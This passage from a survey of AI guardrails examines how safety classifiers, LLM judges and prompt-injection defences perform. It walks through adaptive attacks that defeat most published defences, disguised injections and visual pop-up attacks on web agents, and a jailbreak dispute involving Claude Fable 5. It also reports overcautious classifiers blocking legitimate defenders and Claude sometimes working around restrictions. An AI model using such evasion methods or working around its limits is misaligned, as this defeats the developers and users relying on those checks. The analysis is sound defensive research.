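| Separate input and output classifiers (rebuilt) | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
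| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The large fall in cost is clear, but the ranking by vulnerabilities is less certain because so few were found. One more discovery against the final system would have raised its rate to 1.0, slightly above the exchange classifier's.

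For the last two systems, Anthropic also changed the bounty by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with marking schemes, and paying more for attacks that worked on many questions. These changes should have made the attackers more effective, so the later systems may be better than their rates suggest. But the classifiers protected different models, and the number of queries is a poor measure of the attackers' skill.

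Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of January 2025, but the rebuilt version of the old system refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the improvement therefore came before the exchange classifier, the cascade and the probe were added. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it.

### Ten public guardrails on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports much worse results. Young tested ten publicly available classifiers from companies and research groups, including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba, on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only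 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it was far less accurate than Qwen3Guard-8B on the public prompts.

Young suggests the classifiers may have seen the public prompts during training, a problem known as contamination. He infers this from the drop in accuracy but concedes he cannot prove it. The new prompts may instead have been harder or of a different kind.

The two sets also differ in their mix. Going by the study's totals, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. A classifier that allows nearly everything will score much better on the public set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young also reports accuracy on all harmful prompts together, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

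| Classifier | Fall in overall accuracy | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | about 90% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | about 22% | 19–27% |

The figures are ranges because we don't know how many of the ten new harmless prompts each classifier got right. LlamaGuard's apparent sharp drop comes almost entirely from the changed mix of harmful and harmless prompts, since it did about equally poorly on old and new harmful prompts. Granite shows no clear loss either. But Qwen3Guard's drop is real and far too large for the small sample to explain.

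Part of that drop may be due to disagreement about what counts as harmful. The new "attacks" include customers pleading for an exception to a returns deadline and people asking about a company's security procedures. Granting the exception might break a shop's rules, but a general safety classifier isn't designed to enforce them. Young reports that the people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but the classifiers' developers may have used a different definition of harm. He also wrote the prompts himself, in styles he expected to succeed.

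Definitions can affect scores on established benchmarks too. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed a sample of its classifier's errors on public tests and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts that the benchmark had mislabelled. The reviewers applied HaloGuard's own constitution, so this result is stronger evidence that the two sets of rules disagree than that the classifier was right.

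Young also found a failure unrelated to definitions. Two of the classifiers answered the prompt instead of judging it, in 11% and 14% of their responses. Both are language models adapted for classification, and some prompts evidently made them behave like ordinary chatbots again.

### Why the results differ so much

The two sets of experiments measure different things. Young counts single prompts, while Anthropic counts a vulnerability as high-risk only if it works on at least six of eight questions and gets useful answers out of the protected model. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful exchange in five, and its misses are independent. An attacker who tries each question once would get six or more past it about once in 800 attempts. Real attackers would probably succeed more often, because misses are not independent (a good disguise often works on several questions) and attackers can retry.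 Still, a classifier could do badly on Young's measure and well on Anthropic's.

Young's classifiers also had less context. They received one prompt with no answer, whereas Anthropic's final system receives the whole exchange and the protected model's activations. A request that is ambiguous on its own may become much clearer once the answer begins.

Anthropic's classifiers also cover a much narrower domain. Mo, Wen and colleagues (*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, 2026) tested classifiers on 32,460 examples from 15 categories of harm. They found that the categories need different boundaries, which are difficult to fit into one model. Their alternative, which sends each case to a specialised classifier, generalised better to data outside its training domain.

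A narrow domain also makes it easier to set a good threshold. Few ordinary conversations come near chemical weapons, so a classifier can be strict about the subject and still block very little traffic. But the shop's proper and improper refund requests use the same words and may differ only in the payment record, so a strict threshold would block many honest customers.

A classifier's performance can also depend on its training data. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained small classifiers on one collection of prompts and tested them on others. Their largest model had an F1 score of 87.5 on new prompts from the collection it had trained on, but 79.0 and 70.0 on two others. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe cases that the classifier flags) on a scale from 0 to 100.

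A classifier trained on a detailed constitution can still wrongly flag most safe prompts in some of the languages it was trained on. HaloGuard's constitution has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, and its smaller model averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks. The model's training data includes eight Indic and six Southeast Asian languages, but it wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in the Indic group and 62.7% in the Southeast Asian group. The developers attribute these errors to thin coverage of the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts in those languages.

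For agents, the most worrying gap is between how classifiers perform on chat and on actions. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used ATBench, a set of records of agents working through long tasks with tools, to test classifiers built for prompts and answers. LlamaGuard-3-8B scored an F1 of 7.3, and two versions of Qwen3Guard scored 8.3 and 9.8. F1 lies between precision and recall, so each classifier had at least one of the two below 10%. The smaller Qwen3Guard model did far better on chat, scoring between 66 and 86 on standard tests with prompts and answers.

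To close the gap, Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in several formats, including conversations and records of one or more agents at work. They trained the smaller Qwen3Guard model to give different versions of the same case similar internal representations. Its score on ATBench rose from 9.8 to 66.4, almost the same as GPT-5.2's, but reached only 42.6 without the training on similar representations. Its scores on prompts and answers barely changed. The model seems to learn something that carries over between formats, although a score of 66.4 still leaves many errors.

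The unfamiliar format also makes thresholds less reliable. Before the extra training, the model's confidence on ATBench differed from its actual accuracy by 49 percentage points on average, so a threshold that a developer had chosen using chats would have worked quite differently on agent records. The extra training included a penalty for misplaced confidence, especially overconfidence, and reduced the difference to 8 points.

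Pham and colleagues claim that their classifier generalises across the formats they studied, but they don't claim that it generalises to entirely new kinds of harm, tools or policies. If a shop introduced store credit and relied on a trained classifier to enforce its rules on store credit, it would be safest to add the new violations to the constitution, generate examples and retrain the classifier. If the shop used a model judge instead, it could change the rule by editing a prompt.

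## Do language models that read the rules at run time apply them consistently?

Language models used as judges usually apply rules sensibly, but not consistently. For example, a shop can add a rule about store credit by writing one sentence, and a capable model will follow it most of the time. But the model's verdict on the same case may change if someone moves an exception to the top of the policy, reorders the rules or adds a harmless document to the text.

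### How a judge reaches a verdict

A judge receives the rules, the context (what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far) and the proposed action. It often writes out some reasoning before its verdict. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) puts the developer's policy in the system instruction, which is meant for trusted text, and the record of the agent's work in a region marked as untrusted. Its judge writes a short analysis, then lists the rules the agent broke.

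In effect, the model calculates a probability:

P(block | rules, context, action)

A language model that reads its rules at run time can be given a new rule without retraining. But the model also receives the exact wording of the rules and everything else in the context, and it may not ignore the details that shouldn't matter. A programmer who writes a rule in code chooses which facts the rule uses, whereas a language model judge processes all the text it receives.

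Some small differences in wording should change the verdict. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a failed tool call breaks a rule against attempting an operation but not a rule against completing it. A good judge has to respond to differences like this one and ignore differences in style.

### Policies from a different source

Feng and colleagues trained their judges on 10,939 examples with policies of one to 100 rules. Some examples changed only the policy and others only the agent's behaviour, so a judge could not do well by looking at the policy or the behaviour alone. They then tested the judges on their own held-out cases and on DynaBench, a set of user-defined rules from *DynaGuard* (2025), which had trained a judge on such rules.

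| Judge | Accuracy on AdaGuard's test | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 58.9% | 51.9% |

About half the cases in each test are violations, so guessing would score about 50%. Each specialised judge did much better on the kind of policy it was trained on. Qwen3Guard received the policies too, but still applied its built-in categories of harm and scored little better than guessing.

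Going by the reported precision and recall, AdaGuard-8B's false positives rose from 3% in its own test to 21% in DynaBench, while the share of violations it missed rose from 18% to 25%. GPT-5.2 missed only 6% of violations in AdaGuard's test but flagged 42% of the permitted cases. Feng and colleagues say their results do not establish that the judge transfers to new policies without further training. The lower DynaBench score is the better guide to how AdaGuard would handle a shop's own rules.

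### Rules that depend on other rules

Real policies contain exceptions and conditions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. In the easiest policies, each rule stood alone. The next level added exceptions that could waive a rule and conditions that could make it stricter. The hardest policies expressed similar structures in invented terms, which the judge had to learn from the policy itself.

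GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set of violated rules in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels. This test is much stricter than deciding whether to block, because conversations broke about six rules on average and a judge needs to find only one of them to block correctly. GPT-5.5's list and the correct list differed on 10%, 15% and 31% of the rules that appeared in either.

When rules were independent, a common mistake was for judges to match a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was denying it. When a policy had exceptions, judges often relied on one phrase that seemed to trigger an exception and overlooked details that ruled it out. For example, if the shop's policy allowed late returns of faulty goods, a judge could wrongly apply that exception when a customer mentioned a fault in a different product.

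Smaller judges did better when asked about one rule at a time. In cases with exceptions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b found the exact set 2.0% of the time when it read the whole policy, and 42.3% of the time when it judged each rule separately with the relevant exceptions attached. Judging rules separately takes more computation, and someone has to first match each exception to its rule.

### Judges that write their own checks

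A model can also turn the rules into a program and run it to check whether an agent complied. In *GuardAgent*, Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had a model read the rules and the agent's log, plan the comparisons and write code to carry them out. They tested this on 316 requests for hospital data, where access depended on the user's role, and 200 web tasks with six rules, such as one against renting a car without a driving licence.

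GuardAgent, using GPT-4, gave the right verdict in 98.7% of the hospital cases and 90.0% of the web cases, compared with 97.5% and 82.5% for GPT-4 acting as an ordinary judge. In one hospital case, an ordinary judge added the diagnosis database to the list of databases a nurse could use, apparently because the nurse's question required it. GuardAgent's program checked the request against the actual list and blocked it.

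The program makes the comparison reliable, but a model still has to recognise which rule applies. GuardAgent with GPT-4 did worst on a rule that restricted films, music and video to users in certain countries, because it failed to connect some requests with the rule. GuardAgent also had worked examples and ready-made functions for checking these particular rules. Without them, its accuracy on the hospital cases fell to 90.8%, which is probably closer to what a developer should expect with an unfamiliar policy.

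In *AGrail*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a judge that accumulates checks as it works. One copy of a model retrieves checks stored for similar actions and revises them. Another copy discards redundant or wrong ones and applies the rest, sometimes using a tool. On kinds of website kept out of training, checks learned elsewhere raised the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 89.7% to 93.9%, and that of the weaker GPT-4o-mini from 65.9% to 68.0%.

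Models that learn from cases can also be inconsistent because their accuracy can depend on the order of the cases. When Luo and colleagues shuffled the cases, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy varied by about 8 points around an average of 73%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's varied by about one point. So with a weak model, whether a customer gets a refund could depend on which customers came earlier.

The results also suggest that judges need specific rules. As ordinary judges with no worked examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o got 93% and 96% of the web cases right. On operating-system tasks, where they had only general safety requirements, they allowed 50% and 52% of harmless actions. The tasks were different, so vague requirements may not explain the whole gap. AGrail allowed 95.6% of the same actions under general criteria.

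### The same rules in different words

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested consistency by rewriting a policy without changing its meaning. The researchers restructured sentences, replaced words with synonyms or moved exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that each rewrite was equivalent. LLM judges then evaluated the same records of agents' behaviour under the original and rewritten policies. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the researchers measured that variation and subtracted it.

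Across four small commercial models, the rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond this background level. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no changes beyond the background level, so a shop may be able to avoid much of this problem by paying for a larger model. The 9.1% may also overstate the problem in ordinary use, because half the cases the researchers used from their main benchmark were ambiguous by design, compared with about 10% in the full benchmark. Even so, 18% to 43% of the changes occurred in clear-cut cases under equivalent rewrites.

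The judges did respond to the policy's meaning. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. On these figures, the real change had at least three times the effect of cosmetic changes, although Weng and colleagues describe judges as reacting to both with comparable strength.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, found a more serious failure in small open models. They took cases that broke a rule, then deleted that rule from the policy, which made the cases permissible. DynaGuard-8B switched to the correct verdict only 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so 64% of the time, and 82% when it could reason first. DynaGuard seems to have learned what violations usually look like and to rely on that even when the policy no longer forbids the behavior. If the shop dropped its ban on refunds to gift cards,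 such a judge might keep enforcing it.

Shuffling the list of rules also lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B with reasoning kept the same average accuracy, but its verdicts on individual cases agreed across orderings only 89% of the time. So even when average accuracy is stable, some customers could get a different answer under the same policy if its rules were listed in another order.

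### Adding a harmless document

Agents read many documents that have nothing to do with the rules. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether such documents affect a check's verdict. The study used three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which received the same prompt template.

One study tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful requests, each with and without five related passages from Wikipedia. The passages were harmless, so adding them should not have changed a guardrail's verdict. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and the rate for individual guardrails ranged from 3% to 24%. About 72% of the changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

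They then tested the guardrails on answers, using 54,179 responses from eight models. The guardrails judged the same answer with and without the passages next to the request, and their verdicts changed in 8.4% of cases on average. The researchers checked a sample of 150 changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

A single passage caused most of the effect. When gpt-oss-20b judged answers, one passage changed 12.4% of its verdicts, and eight changed 15.5%. Irrelevant passages also changed verdicts, although usually somewhat fewer. The paper concludes that even one harmless, irrelevant document can reduce a guardrail's quality, but it reports no test of a single irrelevant document. The single passages came from a search for related material, and the irrelevant ones were added five at a time.

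On 1,569 harmless requests, passages changed about 14% of verdicts, mostly correcting them. This suggests that encyclopaedic text makes whatever accompanies it look safer, which reduces false positives on harmless requests but makes harmful ones harder to detect. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails, it raised the share of changes that were for the worse when they judged requests. More reasoning reduced gpt-oss-120b's rate of changed verdicts by only about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers.

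This gives developers another reason to limit what a judge reads. Anthropic keeps tool results out of its judge's input to block planted instructions, and doing so should also prevent harmless but irrelevant text from affecting the judge's decisions.

### Rules kept only in the agent's prompt

When a developer writes the rules only into the agent's own instructions, the agent's model has to do its job and enforce the rules at the same time. Xiang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 and their hospital rules. The agent gave the right access verdict in 81.0% of cases, compared with 97.5% for a separate judge. It correctly answered only 3.2% of the questions it was supposed to answer.

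In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of rule, which tells an agent to stick to its job. They wrote instructions for 21 agents, including a bank assistant and a medical appointment scheduler, listing what each was permitted and forbidden to do. Every agent received 50 legitimate questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from an academic knowledge test. It also received versions of the off-topic questions that had the same answers but were disguised as part of its job.

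The researchers then added a reminder after each question, telling the model to go back to its instructions before answering. The table gives the English results for five models.

| Model | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Disguised, with reminder | Legitimate questions accepted | Legitimate, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 69.7% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
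| Qwen-3 (30B) | 81.9% | 24.0% | 96.8% | 84.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 94.2% | 18.2% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 63.4% | 73.4% | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98.9% | 37.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 56.6% |

The reminder of the rule worked very well for Llama and Qwen. Both could evidently apply the rule already, but the question had kept them from doing so. The reminder made Gemma and Flash-Lite refuse many legitimate questions. Mistral (24B) improved in English, but in Hindi the reminder cut its acceptance of legitimate questions from 67% to 19%.

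Models can follow rules in a prompt well. Without a reminder, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95.2% of disguised questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.2%, while both accepted at least 94% of legitimate questions. However, the disguises were fixed in advance, and an attacker could write new ones to suit the model and the reminder.

One lapse can also lead to others. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, answered a disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Its answer stayed in the context and served as an example of ignoring the rule.

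Lei and colleagues reasonably treat an off-topic answer as a warning that the developer has lost control of the agent. But simplifying a fraction for a patient does no harm, and a model that does so might still refuse to reveal the patient's records. The experiment measures how well models follow a rule with little moral weight. Many business rules are similar, including the rule about where a refund goes.

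Training the rules into the model avoids relying on a prompt, but it can also fail in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so principles carried over further than examples. However, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that, during evaluations and internal use, Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

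### What a judge can add to a code rule

A judge can work well in a narrow setting if its developers maintain it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a false positive rate below 1% and a missed violation rate below 2% for a judge in production across various agents. These rates are far better than the results on unfamiliar policies. However, the system covers a limited set of threats, mainly malicious users and off-topic requests, and its developers continually revise it. The rates show what a team can achieve by tuning a judge to its own traffic, but they are weak evidence of how well a judge would apply a new rule.

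For a rule about recorded facts, such as where a refund goes, code can do almost everything a language model judge can, and do it better. A harmless document might also change the judge's decision.

A language model judge is useful when the deciding fact appears only in text, such as a customer's confirmation in the chat. It can also apply a broadly worded rule to an action the rule's author never listed. If the policy forbids returning value by any route other than the original payment method, a judge may recognise that issuing store credit breaks it, even if no rule names the store-credit tool.

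The shop can use both code and the judge, and issue a refund only if both allow it. Code would check the destination and the amount, and the judge would check only whether the customer agreed to this refund to this destination. An inconsistent judge would sometimes delay an honest customer's refund or approve one the customer hadn't confirmed, but the code would still block a refund to the wrong card.

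## What happens when an attacker adapts to the check?

Checks that judge text usually fail against an attacker who studies them and keeps adjusting their attack, even if the checks block nearly every attack in a fixed test. Checks that limit what an agent can do, whatever text it reads, hold up much better. But agents under such limits complete fewer tasks, and some attacks stay within the limits.

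### Why search beats a good average

An adaptive attacker uses the result of each attempt to choose the next, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose an attack works only if four features of its wording are all right, and a random attempt gets each feature right a tenth of the time. Without feedback, an attacker needs about 10,000 attempts. If the attacker can test one feature at a time and keep what works, each feature takes about ten attempts, for a total of about 40. Yet in a test with random attempts, the same check would block 99.99% of them.

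Real checks reveal less than this, but an attacker can still use a confidence score, a stated reason for a refusal or the agent's visible behaviour to tell that an attempt came closer to passing.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient methods use a model's internals to estimate which changes to an attack will help, reinforcement learning trains a model to write better attacks, and search methods vary the most promising attempts. The fourth kind came from more than 500 people in an online competition. The researchers gave the automated attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence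 could be broken at all, not how much computing that would take.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for the others |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
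| Hidden tests | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are both meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting uses special markers, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defenses. Automated search raised the attack success rate above 95% for both, and the human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

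Three of the four filters were small classifiers trained on known attacks and harmless prompts. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The automated attacker received each filter's confidence score along with its verdict, which probably made the search easier. A company could keep the scores secret, but that would not have made these filters secure, because people with limited feedback still got 123 injections past them under the strictest setting.

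Tests of MELON show more directly how much it helps to keep a check secret. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since those calls must have come from the material it read. An attacker who knew nothing about the check succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

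On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A case counted as a human success if any one participant succeeded, and a typical participant would have done much worse. But the collective figure is the relevant one for a shop that opens its agent to the public, because anyone can attack it.

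Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because they didn't test them all with the same benchmarks and attacks. They still consider filters useful against careless or unsophisticated attackers. The filters they broke were much weaker than the classifiers Anthropic tested in its bug bounties. None of the 12 defences fixed in advance which actions the agent could take, so the results are little evidence of how well rules enforced in code hold up.

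### Perfect scores on old attacks

Adaptation is not always needed to break a defence with a perfect score. Sometimes a new set of fixed attacks will do.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed two language models as firewalls between an agent and its tools. One removes private data that a tool call doesn't need. The other, the sanitiser, rewrites each tool result to leave out suspected instructions before the agent reads it. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the sanitiser cut their success rate against a GPT-4o agent from 57.7% to zero. With no attack, the agent completed 74.1% of its tasks, down from 83.0%.

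The researchers then attacked the sanitiser in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using each later stage only on cases where the previous one had failed. The benchmark's own attacks never worked. A set of seven templates that disguised the malicious request as routine information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model given information about the defence revised its attacks over ten rounds and succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%.

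The paper describes the sanitiser's failures as non-trivial only in the adaptive stage, but templates that were not tailored to the sanitiser had already raised the attack success rate from zero to 12.5%, a substantial increase. The templates also accounted for 64 percentage points of the 75.5% total success rate against PromptArmor, a rival defence that detects and deletes suspected injections. Both defences originally scored well in large part because the attacks were old.

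The sanitiser held up better than the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Its design may be stronger because it writes a clean version of the text instead of cutting pieces out, or ten rounds may have been too few to break it.

The same study found that Agent Security Bench (ASB) forced attackers' tools into the set an agent could use. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without a defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. This weakens the ASB result for the permission system Progent, since many of the attacks it blocked there may have been possible only because the benchmark forced those tools in.

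### Web pages that look ordinary

An agent that browses the web can encounter a pop-up whose text is entirely normal but whose button leads somewhere harmful. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 such pages from ten real websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes: downloading a file, typing into a fake sign-in page and granting a permission. They made separate sets for computer-use agents, which work from screenshots alone, and browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. The button's destination appeared only in the page's code, so a check that examined only the screenshot could not identify it.

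The attacker knew how each defence worked but not its internal weights, and had up to ten rounds to revise a page. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful action before any alarm. The averages for fixed pages are calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Defence | Agent | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Browser-use | 15.9% | 80.6% |
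| SnapGuard | Computer-use | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Browser-use | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| DeAction | Computer-use | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Computer-use | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of 11 defences | Browser-use | 81.4% | 92.0% |
| Average of 10 defences | Computer-use | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Most of these defences had already failed on the fixed pages, so adapting the attack could make little difference. The averages of about 92% therefore mainly show that the defences missed a new kind of attack. SnapGuard, by contrast, scored well on the fixed pages, and its score collapsed when the attacker adapted. Nearly all its alarms had come from a test of the screenshot's visual complexity, which happened to be triggered by the pages' plain borders rather than by the attack. The attacker could avoid those alarms by changing the background.

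DeAction held up best on browser-use agents. It compares each proposed action with the user's task, which an attacker can't rewrite. But with those agents it raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. Zhang and colleagues had replaced DeAction's original model with Qwen3-VL-8B, the same small model that ran the agents. A stronger model might do better on both attacks and harmless pages.

### Watching many attempts at once

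In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated method had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The accounts used were exempt from bans. AISI advises developers to monitor patterns across many interactions, because such a method is hard to stop by checking one interaction at a time.

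An attacker who keeps trying inputs until one passes the check leaves a pattern that no single attempt would show. A shop might see one refused refund request as an honest mistake, but 200 slightly different versions from the same card or device would be hard to explain that way. The shop could then suspend the account before a version gets through. Suspending the account goes further than Claude Code's per-session limit on blocked actions.

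Attackers can respond by spreading attempts over many accounts, or by practising on a different agent. Zhang and colleagues tuned pages against Qwen3-VL-8B, then tested the most successful ones on agents built on two other models. The unchanged pages worked in 84% to 95% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of agent. An attacker who can rent or download a similar agent with the same defence may need very few attempts on the real one, which would leave little for monitoring to detect.

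### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

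According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company considers this a minor jailbreak that reached only into the classifiers' "safety margin".

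A safety margin means blocking requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. Suppose a classifier gives each request a score for danger and blocks anything at or above a threshold t, while truly harmful requests score h or more when undisguised. A disguise that lowers the score by d gets a harmful request with score h through only if

d > h − t

Lowering t widens the margin, h − t, so attackers have to disguise their requests better. But the classifier then blocks every harmless request that scores between t and h. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

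After the report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The company said that, as of 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It had already expressed doubt that any model could resist jailbreaks perfectly in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

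Critics argued that nothing had needed fixing. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and that the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into tests of the repairs. Defenders do this every day, and in her view no developer can remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. If she is right, most of the blocks behind the new classifier's 99% figure are false positives.

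Kahn (2026) describes her position slightly differently in Fortune, saying she accepts that the jailbreak was easy but argues that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighs the risk. Either way, the dispute is about where the forbidden category begins, which a test of the classifier cannot settle.

Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they argued other models could do the same things and that Fable 5's guardrails were already notoriously oversensitive. Senator Mark Warner criticised the government for acting without a transparent process or consistent standards. The government had reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That inference is sound, but it doesn't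 account for how much an adversary would gain. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris again objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from working.

Anthropic also rejected a jailbreak claim by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who posted screenshots of supposedly forbidden answers. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said that the hacker had bypassed the model's own refusals, that this does not disable the separate classifiers, and that the answers contained only public information.

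Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale would have helped in June, when people used "jailbreak" to describe everything from a repaired bug to a national security threat.

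### Why blocking one technique says little about the next

The 99% figure is for a technique that Anthropic already had when it trained the classifier. The next attacker will choose a technique that works against the classifier already in place. Blocking one technique completely lowers the average miss rate over known attacks, but it may not change the highest miss rate over all possible attacks.

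Training a model on known attacks has often failed to protect it against attackers who adapt. MetaSecAlign was trained on examples to resist injected instructions, and AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it only 2% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the model, the success rate rose to 96%. They describe a similar pattern in image recognition, where training helped only when developers kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had generated.

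A patch can also seem more precise than it is. Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B, a detector for web agents, on their own attack pages. The share of successful attacks fell from 91.5% to zero for computer-use agents and from 87.0% to zero for browser-use agents. But when they replaced the malicious pop-ups with legitimate ones, the detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of pages for computer-use agents and 76.7% for browser-use agents, compared with 1.1% before retraining. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The starting figures come from a fixed set of attack pages, so the zeros seem to show only that the detector recognises attacks it has learned, not that it would stop those found in a new search.

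Patches are still worth making because they stop people from copying a published attack and force the next attacker to do new work. The time skilled attackers need to find another technique would be a more useful measure for developers than the block rate on the old one.

### CaMeL's alternative

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues took a different approach in 2025. They assumed that some malicious text would get through, and built CaMeL to limit what that text can influence. CaMeL develops Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which the model that makes decisions never reads untrusted text.

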